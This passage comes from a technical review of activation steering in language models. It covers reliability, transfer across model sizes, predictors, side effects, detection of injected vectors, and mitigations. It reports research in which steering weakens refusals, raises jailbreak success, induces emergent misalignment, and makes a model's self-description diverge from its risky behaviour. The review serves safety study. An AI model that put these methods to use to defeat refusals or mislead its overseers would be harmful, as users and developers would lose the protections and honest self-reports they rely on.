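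These conditions favor the vector, because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and coefficient, and every phrasing names the task, so the vector reinforces an instruction already in the prompt. Even so, adding the vector raised accuracy by 0.25 to 0.41 on average over the same prompts without it. Rewording a request is also a milder change than altering what the answers stand for. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same and reassigned the output labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of the function vector did not reverse with them.

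### From multiple choice to free text

The figures for reversed questions all come from tests in which the model chose between two fixed answers. Tan and colleagues used this format because free text is hard to score objectively, and they cited earlier work in which fixed-choice and free-text tests generally agreed. Panickssery and colleagues' own results only partly support that, since their refusal vector changed the model's choices but hardly changed its written answers. The share of written answers that would move the wrong way could therefore be lower or higher than the third of questions that did so in these tests.

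*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024), a review written partly by the same researchers, argues that the usual tests make steering look more effective than it is. It describes a stricter evaluation in which Pres and colleagues used proper baselines and standard comparisons across behaviors, and found Panickssery's method less effective than earlier reports had suggested. Results also depend on the kind of task. In another study covered by the review, function vectors did well on tasks such as translation, but when the task was to change a text's sentiment, they pushed it away from the target.

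Free-text answers also reveal failures that single-letter answers cannot. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger coefficients tended to bring out more of the concept in written answers, but beyond a certain strength the answers became less fluent and followed the instruction less well. Broad targets gave the cleanest directions and the clearest gains, while gains for narrower targets were smaller and less consistent. Even if one vector makes a model more cheerful in general, another may not be able to produce a particular kind of cheerful reply.

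### From what a model says to what it does

Many vectors for safety-related traits come from questions about what the model would do or how it sees itself. Using them to change behavior assumes that how a model describes itself and how it behaves depend on the same thing inside it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by making the same edit both when the model described itself and when it acted.

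They built vectors for risk-taking on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using nine methods that fall into four groups by source. They measured behavior with two games from psychology. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon, with more to win and more to lose at each step. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and one with direct questions about risky activities. They ran the games and questionnaires separately so that answers in one could not influence the other.

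For each vector, they took the difference between the model's responses with the vector added and with it subtracted. They divided this by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors, and required a value above 3.5 in the intended direction. The table gives the medians.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
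| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions of people changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change its behavior in any of 40, even at higher coefficients. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its behavior in all 16 tests and had little effect on its questionnaire answers.

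Only the vectors from task instructions affected both, and much of their effect came from a shortcut. The instructions included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible", which encourage large numbers as much as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues made 12 vectors for such shortcuts, including a preference for larger quantities, and removed those directions from the steering vectors. After that, the instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behavior, compared with 74 per cent for the vectors from the model's own choices.

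The researchers also added a vector that changes behavior and subtracted one that changes questionnaire answers. In 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the model's behavior and its answers then moved in opposite directions. Someone with access to the activations could therefore make a model describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks.

The result covers one trait in fairly small models, and the researchers read behavior from the probabilities of a single decision instead of a long task. The units also measure how far an effect exceeds that of random vectors, not how many more cards the model turns over. Even so, the result weakens the evidence for earlier vectors that researchers tested only by asking the model about itself. For instance, Cao and colleagues' power-seeking vector made Llama 2 say it wanted to be President, which is little evidence about what the model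 would do with real power.

### Other models and other sizes

Researchers normally can't add one model's steering vector to another model, because activations differ in length and the same position in an activation has a different role in each model. Closely related models can be an exception, as Cao and colleagues found with Llama 2 and Vicuna. Usually researchers can reuse only the method and have to make a new vector for each model.

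In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One was the original form of function vector, which sums the average outputs of selected attention heads. The other was the task vector, which replaces the activation at one layer with an activation recorded on a prompt with worked examples. For 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, they compared each model's accuracy when it had the vector but no examples to its accuracy when it had five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many model-task combinations reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

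| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best combination of layer, coefficient and number of heads, about a quarter of the function vectors did not reach half of what five examples achieved. The default settings came from a study in which about ten heads were enough for GPT-J. On Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' design that would explain such differences. Their result is less encouraging than Nadaf's, perhaps partly because steering is easier when the prompt names the task.

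An edit can also succeed on two models but be specific to the task on only one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared function vectors with other directions of the same length. On Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. On Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three nonrandom comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction reached only 0.18 on Qwen, so a comparison with that direction alone would have missed the lack of specificity.

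Although individual vectors don't transfer, behaviors that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in another. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between steerability on Llama and on Qwen, or 0.59 with changed prompts. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same questions, so the agreement may come as much from how well the questions were written as from similar concepts inside the models.

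The evidence on size points in different directions. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and found that the effect shrank as the models grew. They summarize the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

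This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three sizes, so nearly all of the decline is between the smallest two. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points, so its good fit is no reason to trust it at other sizes. Ali and colleagues studied only refusal and left larger coefficients for later work. These might restore the effect in the larger models.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found the opposite trend in five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The average effect more than tripled, and the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, though that number levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked more consistently on the larger models, and reasonably well on all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Steering also works on some much more capable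 models. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected its behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites other work showing that larger models were not necessarily more steerable, and that a model was often easier to push one way along a trait than the other. Ali and colleagues also found that reducing refusals was easier than increasing them at every model size. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusals close to their maximum.

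### Predicting success before steering

Since results vary so much by behavior, it would help to know beforehand which vectors will work. Researchers have tested three kinds of predictor, all computable from activations without steering the model.

Agreement among the pairwise differences is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Braun found, in a single model, that vectors with higher agreement steer more reliably. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

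Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured how well the positive and negative activations separate, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Here v is the difference-in-means vector, and a group's total variance is the sum of the variances of each number in the activation. If v has length 3 and each group has a total variance of 9, the ratio is 3²/(9 + 9), or 0.5. This ratio includes the spread in every dimension, while the index d′ that Braun used includes only the spread along the line between the two means.

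*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tries to predict where steering will work by applying the logit lens, which reads a layer's activations through the model's output layer. At each layer, it counts how often the correct answer gets the highest score. The paper tests this on five models, using 24 concepts with two possible answers each.

| Predictor | Behaviors or concepts | Models | Rank correlation with steering success |
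|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among differences | 38 | 6 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 38 | 6 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Readability through the output layer | 24 | 5 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation with steerability on all six models. The difference is so small that the choice between them hardly matters. Pooled over all models, the ratio's ordinary correlation with steerability was 0.76, which accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation. That is strong enough to help screen a list of behaviors, but too weak to establish that any particular one can be steered. The ratio worked better for comparing datasets at the same layer (a rank correlation of 0.72) than for comparing layers within a dataset (0.56).

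The higher correlations between readability and steering effect depend partly on easy cases, since concepts that the output layer cannot read at all had almost no steering effect. Among concepts with readability above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on the two smaller models for which the paper highlights this problem, though it stayed at 0.84 or above on three others. Across tasks that varied more in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. On Gemma 2 2B, choosing the layer by readability gave the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five families of facts, but for geography it gave a layer where steering had almost no effect.

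Nadaf's results seem to contradict this predictor. In 10 of his 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector worked although the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for capitals reached an accuracy of 0.88 at layer 4, while the correct capital was among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring words at most 6 per cent of the time. Only three combinations showed the reverse. The conflict probably arises because the two kinds of vector have different tasks. A vector that pushes every prompt towards "Paris" has to raise one word's score, so its alignment with the output layer matters, whereas a function vector has to produce a different capital for each country, which no fixed push towards particular words can do.

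A small trial may be more useful than any of these measures. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* notes that vectors that work on the original kind of prompt tend to work on other kinds, and suggests testing them in a few contexts first. Nadaf reached a similar conclusion for function vectors.

### Why a vector fails

A steering vector might be unreliable because it is a bad estimate of a good direction, because no single direction can capture how the model encodes the behavior, or because the dataset covers several behaviors that the model handles separately. All three can produce low agreement among pairwise differences. For example, if half the differences are (1, 2) and half are (1, −2), their mean is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the mean. The variation in the second coordinate could be noise or could reflect two distinct groups, but the average cosine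 is the same in both cases.

Random error is the easiest explanation to check, because a researcher can make the vector twice from separate samples and compare the results. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but those made from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. They used 250 examples for their main tests, so too few examples cannot explain why steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on a third of the questions.

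More data does not remove a systematic error, such as a quirk of wording shared by the examples. Two ways to test for such an error are to remove shortcut directions with Kocielnik and colleagues' method and to train a vector by gradient descent on the same examples. If the trained vector works on new inputs where the difference-in-means vector failed, then adding one vector was enough and the averaging caused the failure. The large gap between the two kinds of vector on AxBench suggests that this happens often, at least for that kind of task.

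Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for estimation error in artificial activations where they had planted the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. It was only weakly related to how many other features were active and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This explains why the ratio could predict steerability, but the experiment depends on a true direction existing, and a real behavior that resists steering may not have one.

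Braun favors the second explanation in his thesis. He argues that steering vectors become unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior, as with the curved encodings of days and months. Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so a vector that works on one kind of prompt shows only that the encoding is roughly linear for those prompts. Success across very different prompts is better evidence that one direction represents the concept throughout.

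*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a test to predict whether steering will work at a given layer. The test tries to recover the answer from the layer's activation in two ways, with the logit lens and with a small nonlinear network trained to do so. If neither recovers the answer, the layer does not yet contain the concept, and no edit there should work. If both do, ordinary steering should work. If only the network does, the paper concludes that the encoding is nonlinear. For geography on Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered the answer every time, and the logit lens did so 28 per cent of the time.

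That last inference goes too far, because the logit lens is only one linear readout, and a concept can lie along a straight direction that it does not use. In the same study, a trained linear probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. A more direct test is to let the edit vary with the activation, for example by following a fitted curve. If the reversals then disappear on new inputs, the fixed direction was the problem.

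To test whether a dataset mixes several behaviors, a researcher can divide it by topic or by clusters in the activation differences, make a vector from each part, and try every vector on every part. If each vector works only on its own part, there is probably no single concept to steer. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some of their datasets barely responded to steering. The best example so far is the risk-taking study, where vectors made from a model's choices in one game had large effects on that game, but only 7 per cent of the effect carried over to the other. Psychologists have found that people's willingness to take risks also differs between areas of life, with a general tendency explaining only part of it. In these models the general tendency appears to be very small, so a vector that makes a model cautious in a card game probably won't do much to make it cautious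 elsewhere.

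## Side effects of steering

A steering vector can change the length of a model's answers, the quality of its writing and what it refuses, even if the vector fails to make the model cautious in a second game. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that researchers usually look for such changes only after steering, and on a few hand-picked measures.

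### Three causes

A steering vector may contain more than its target concept, because averaging keeps any difference that most contrast pairs share. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* gives two examples of side effects from earlier work. A vector for happiness made a model comply with harmful requests, and an SAE feature for awareness of gender bias also increased age bias.

Concepts can also overlap in activation space, so even a perfect vector for one concept can affect others. For example, if the directions for happiness and refusal are partly opposed, steering towards happiness also steers away from refusal. Better contrast pairs would not help, because the overlap is in the model. The side effect in the happiness example could arise either because the happy texts were also more agreeable or because the model's directions for happiness and compliance overlap.

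A large edit in any direction can do damage by pushing activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 gives a vector of length √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, that points 45 degrees away from the original. Most current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so a longer steering vector makes the original content a smaller part of the layer's input.

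| Length of added vector | Turn | New length | Original part after rescaling to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11° | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 27° | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 45° | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 63° | 22.4 | 4.5 |

The extra length that steering adds stays in the residual stream, so later layers have less influence than they had during training. For example, if steering lengthens an activation from 10 to about 15, a vector of length 5 added by a later layer is only about a third as long as the activation, instead of half.

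Two checks help distinguish these causes. If random vectors of the same length do the same damage, the size of the edit is probably the cause. Reversing the vector should reverse a side effect that comes from a mixed vector or an overlap, but not one that comes from size. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, which suggests mixed or overlapping concepts.

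### How 67 behaviors affect one another

Ong and colleagues measured side effects systematically on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviors, from conciseness and initiative to empathy and refusal, and built a table of what steering each one does to all the others. They call it a cross-effect matrix, and made it as follows:

1. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behavior and kept only the vectors that reliably changed their own behavior.
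2. For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients that left the text fluent, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 20 per cent.
3. They steered the model on 96 prompts, including coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful requests. They used five coefficients across the range and sampled four answers at each.
4. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
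5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores. They averaged the slopes and multiplied by the width of the range.

Each entry in the matrix is the change in one behavior's score as another behavior's vector goes from its most negative setting to its most positive. If the empathy score falls from 3.0 to 2.6 as the conciseness vector goes from one end of its range to the other, the entry is −0.4. The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

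| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that steered their own behavior | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 | 1,676 of 3,432 | 1,562 of 3,102 |
| Average per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Pairs with opposite effects on each other | 39 | 95 | 53 |

Between a third and a half of possible side effects were statistically significant. The typical one changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest side effect on Gemma-3-4B came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the score for initiative by 1.09. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered six entries of the matrix. Since the edits also had to leave the text fluent, most of these side effects probably come from mixed vectors or overlapping concepts rather than from the size of the edit.

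Many side effects of steering are versions of one effect. A single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. Steering towards the elaborate end raises initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help together. These behaviors are much less correlated in ordinary answers, where the main pattern accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. Wordiness does not explain all the side effects, however, because about half of the significant ones hardly changed when the researchers removed the pattern.

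The side effects between two behaviors are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent.

This can happen because the vector that produces a behavior differs from the vector that measures it. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviors A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model shows each behavior in proportion to the dot product of its activation with (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Each steering vector raises its own behavior by 1. Steering towards A also raises B by 0.5, but steering towards B lowers A by 0.5. The cosine between the two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both side effects. In Ong and colleagues'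 data, cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of its variants explained 23 per cent.

Their own forecast keeps the two kinds of vector separate. They train a linear probe r for each behavior, four or five layers after the edit. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for steering with v is

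predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

Both parts come from fewer than 2,100 ordinary, unsteered answers. For a vector it had not seen, the forecast's ranking of the affected behaviors had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured order, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation between 0.83 and 0.91. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

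Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which is too strong for correlations below 0.4, especially since they tested only behaviors that the probes could read well. Knowing which behaviors tend to change under any steering was a better way to find the largest side effects, but it requires measurements from other vectors. Their predictions are good enough to suggest what to test first. The scores also need some caution. Two language models agreed closely on them, but one of the researchers, who rated 15 behaviors without seeing the scores, matched the main judge well on only four.

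### Fluency and general abilities

Ong and colleagues kept their edits within a range where the text stayed fluent. Yang and colleagues tested what happens as steering gets stronger, using 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Their 15 measures cover the strength of the target concept as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

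The table shows how four methods changed the smaller model's scores, which are on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, which the researchers did not use to make the edits.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
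| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The difference-in-means vector reduced fluency almost as much as it strengthened the concept. Trained edits had a better balance between the two, perhaps because their training rewards good text as well as the concept. Switching languages hardly changed the gain in the concept for most methods but often made the side effects worse. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. A developer who checks only whether the target behavior survives on new inputs would miss these larger side effects.

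Across the suite, methods with an adjustable strength generally did more harm as they expressed the concept more strongly. Yang and colleagues averaged the losses on eleven measures, dividing each loss by the measure's range. By this standard, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also did more damage. Heyman and Vandeputte's method had an average loss of 0.12 on the larger model. An average can hide a serious problem, though, because a model that lost all its ability on one measure and nothing on the other ten would have an average loss of only 0.09.

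### Weakened refusals

Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and steering them towards an apparently unrelated trait can undo some of that training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. None of the traits was explicitly about refusing, though some, such as opposition to LGBTQ rights, were not benign. They measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak prompts.

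On plain requests, the vectors usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak prompt, some vectors raised the rate, often by more than 30 points and by as much as 57, while others lowered it by as much as 50. In the most prominent example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent of requests without steering, 42 per cent with a self-awareness vector, and 80 per cent with both the vector and a jailbreak prompt. The rise to 42 per cent is exceptional, since the average change on plain requests in that model was only 3.3 points.

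A vector's effect on safety did not always fit its label. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, as one might expect of traits that favor going along with the user, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. Li, Fastowski and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the cosine between a vector and that direction correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on jailbreaks. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relation. These correlations are based on few vectors, about nine per model judging from the reported statistics.

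Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors reduced the average effect by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model, which suggests that overlap with that direction is not the whole explanation. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may restore the removed part.

Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals. This may not conflict with the other group's result, because Ong and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B, which is close in size to the one model where the other group also found no relation, and they did not test jailbreaks. Still, a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction is not enough to show that a vector is safe.

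The main jailbreak results have no random-vector control. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Korznikov and others in which random vectors also weakened refusals, so some of the increase in unsafe answers may come from disturbing the model in general. General disturbance would not explain why the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. The paper also cites a study by Xiong and others in which vectors with more ordinary aims, such as reducing needless refusals and producing answers in a fixed data format, made jailbreaks more successful.

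A random baseline also has limits. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random vectors, scaling each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector moved the target score by 4.23. No random vector matched that, but one in twenty moved it by at least 2.35, more than half as far. The paper also tested 320 vectors made from the original contrast pairs after swapping the positive and negative examples in a random subset. Four of these moved the score further than the real vector did, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Random vectors therefore estimate general disturbance, but a vector from shuffled pairs may still contain much of the concept it is supposed to lack.

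### Misalignment induced by steering

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, where a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, also becomes harmful in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether steering can also cause it. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model and gave it harmful requests, mostly unrelated to code.

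The table shows the percentage of requests in one of their two benchmarks, HEx-PHI, that received an answer both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

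Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model tested, on both benchmarks. The steered answers also contained less stray code, so they would be easier to use. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen3.5-27B.

The control vectors in this case came from models fine-tuned on secure examples, and they did not raise the rate comparably. This shows that the unsafe content of the training data matters, not just the fine-tuning. This control is a more relevant comparison than a random vector, but it does not measure how much harm a vector of that size would do regardless of its direction.

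Very strong steering can make a model so incoherent that a safety test counting only harmful answers would score it as perfectly safe. When Cao, Lou and colleagues raised the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers rose to 37 per cent and then fell. At twice the strength that produced the peak, the rate was zero, but only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

It is less clear that the results show misalignment in the original sense. Cao, Lou and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while expressing harmful views in open conversation. Their benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, so they may mainly measure a loss of refusals. In earlier work, Korznikov and others reported that the effects of their vectors mostly stayed within one area, while Dunefsky and Cohan found that vectors for writing vulnerable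 code also led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Developers are unlikely to build a vector from insecure code by accident, but they could end up with a similar one by using someone else's vectors or making their own from unchecked data.

### Whether models notice an injected vector

A model that could detect steering might report it, or behave differently because of it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in late 2025. The researcher adds a vector for a concept, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

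How often a model reports an injection depends heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that by default denied any injection. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The logit lens showed signs of detection inside the model even when it answered no, though these signs weakened in the last layers. With the document, the model's responses also contained 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected.

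Other experiments suggest simpler explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) added control questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In Llama-3.1-8B, stronger injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, but no better at detecting the injections. This side effect could distort any yes-or-no test of a steered model.

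If Claude also names the injected concept correctly, a general bias towards answering "yes" can't explain its results, but models often get the name wrong. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models could detect an injection and still name the wrong concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the text they were reading, and concluded that the models may be noticing that something is odd without specifically sensing their internal state.

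In December, Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated several on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest candidates for introspection, so he argues that companies with access to those models need to show that the models really differ from open ones.

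Whether detection counts as introspection matters less for steering, because even a crude sense that something is wrong could let a model recognize that someone is steering it. But a model that detects a vector doesn't necessarily resist it. Its report of the injected concept may itself be an effect of steering, if the vector is what makes it talk about that concept.

### What reduces side effects

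The simplest way to reduce side effects is to use a smaller coefficient, but this also weakens the effect on the target. Other methods are meant to limit the side effects while preserving the effect on the target.

Conditional steering leaves most inputs unsteered. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed a version that compares the model's activation on the prompt with a second vector, which represents a condition such as a harmful request, and steers only if the two are similar enough. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and the check catches 45 of them but also flags 19 harmless ones. The method then steers 64 requests instead of 1,000 and misses 5 harmful ones. The 64 steered answers can still have any of the vector's side effects. The method also needs examples to set the second vector and the similarity threshold.

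Heyman and Vandeputte's method adjusts the strength more finely, at every token, according to the activation. This does not by itself prevent damage. In Yang and colleagues' tests, editing one layer with this method raised the concept score by 0.78 but lowered fluency by 0.38. The version that edits all layers lost little fluency, but it needed more training examples than difference-in-means to come close to its best performance.

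Rotation prevents the growth in length. In the earlier example, turning the activation by 45 degrees keeps its length at 10 instead of increasing it to 14.1. The original part still shrinks to 7.1, as it does when the next layer rescales the longer activation. The benefit comes after that, because later layers' outputs keep their normal share of the residual stream.

Vu and Nguyen also limit the edit to one plane and leave everything outside it unchanged. This protects other concepts as long as their directions lie outside the plane, but it limits how far the edit can go. If an activation of length 10 has a part of length 3 in the plane, no rotation within the plane can make its component along the target direction larger than 3. Spherical Steering, another method that rotates activations without changing their length, did not reach an overall improvement of even 0.1 on a scale from 0 to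 2 on the smaller model in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Keeping the length fixed may not be ideal. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that length is also important, and argue for controlling it separately from the angle. This gives the researcher another setting to tune, and it doesn't correct a vector that points partly towards the wrong concept.

Researchers can address that problem directly by removing the part of the steering vector that lies along the direction of the behavior they want to protect. This takes little computation, and if the cosine between the vector and that direction is 0.3, the new vector keeps 95 per cent of the original length. But researchers have to know which behaviors to protect, and the modest results for refusal show that much of the side effect can remain. Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in which making the vectors perpendicular did not stop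 them from interfering with one another.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* looks for the unwanted parts of a steering vector without assuming what they are. The method trains a small sparse autoencoder on differences between matched activations, steers with each direction the autoencoder finds, and uses language models to describe the effects. In a vector made from unsafe and safe answers, it found components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. It used 8,192 prompt-response pairs from each dataset, far more than the few hundred behind a typical steering vector, and several rounds of automated judging.

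None of these methods guarantees that an edit leaves refusals intact, because later layers can turn a seemingly harmless change into one that affects refusals. Cao, Lou and colleagues therefore recommend that developers run safety tests on the steered model as well as the original.

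## Steering written into the weights, and fine-tuning that acts like steering

Cao, Lou and colleagues took vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code, and these vectors made the original models give harmful answers too. Changing the weights can therefore have a similar effect to changing the activations, and in some cases the two changes are exactly the same.

### The same edit in two forms

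Many layers compute Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the output gives

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

so a developer can replace b with b + v and get the same outputs with no steering code. The match requires an edit at every token, because a bias cannot act at some positions and not others. Wu and colleagues compare steering vectors to BitFit, a form of fine-tuning that trains only bias vectors. They note that gradients reach the two differently during training, so the same data may produce different vectors.

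A bias adds the same vector whatever the input is. A change to the matrix can add the vector more strongly for some inputs than for others. Let s be a list of weights that reads the input, and replace W with W + a v sᵀ, where v sᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢsⱼ. The layer then computes

(W + a v sᵀ)x = Wx + a(s·x)v

This is steering with v at a coefficient, a(s·x), that depends on the input. The added matrix has rank one, meaning every column is a multiple of the same vector, v.

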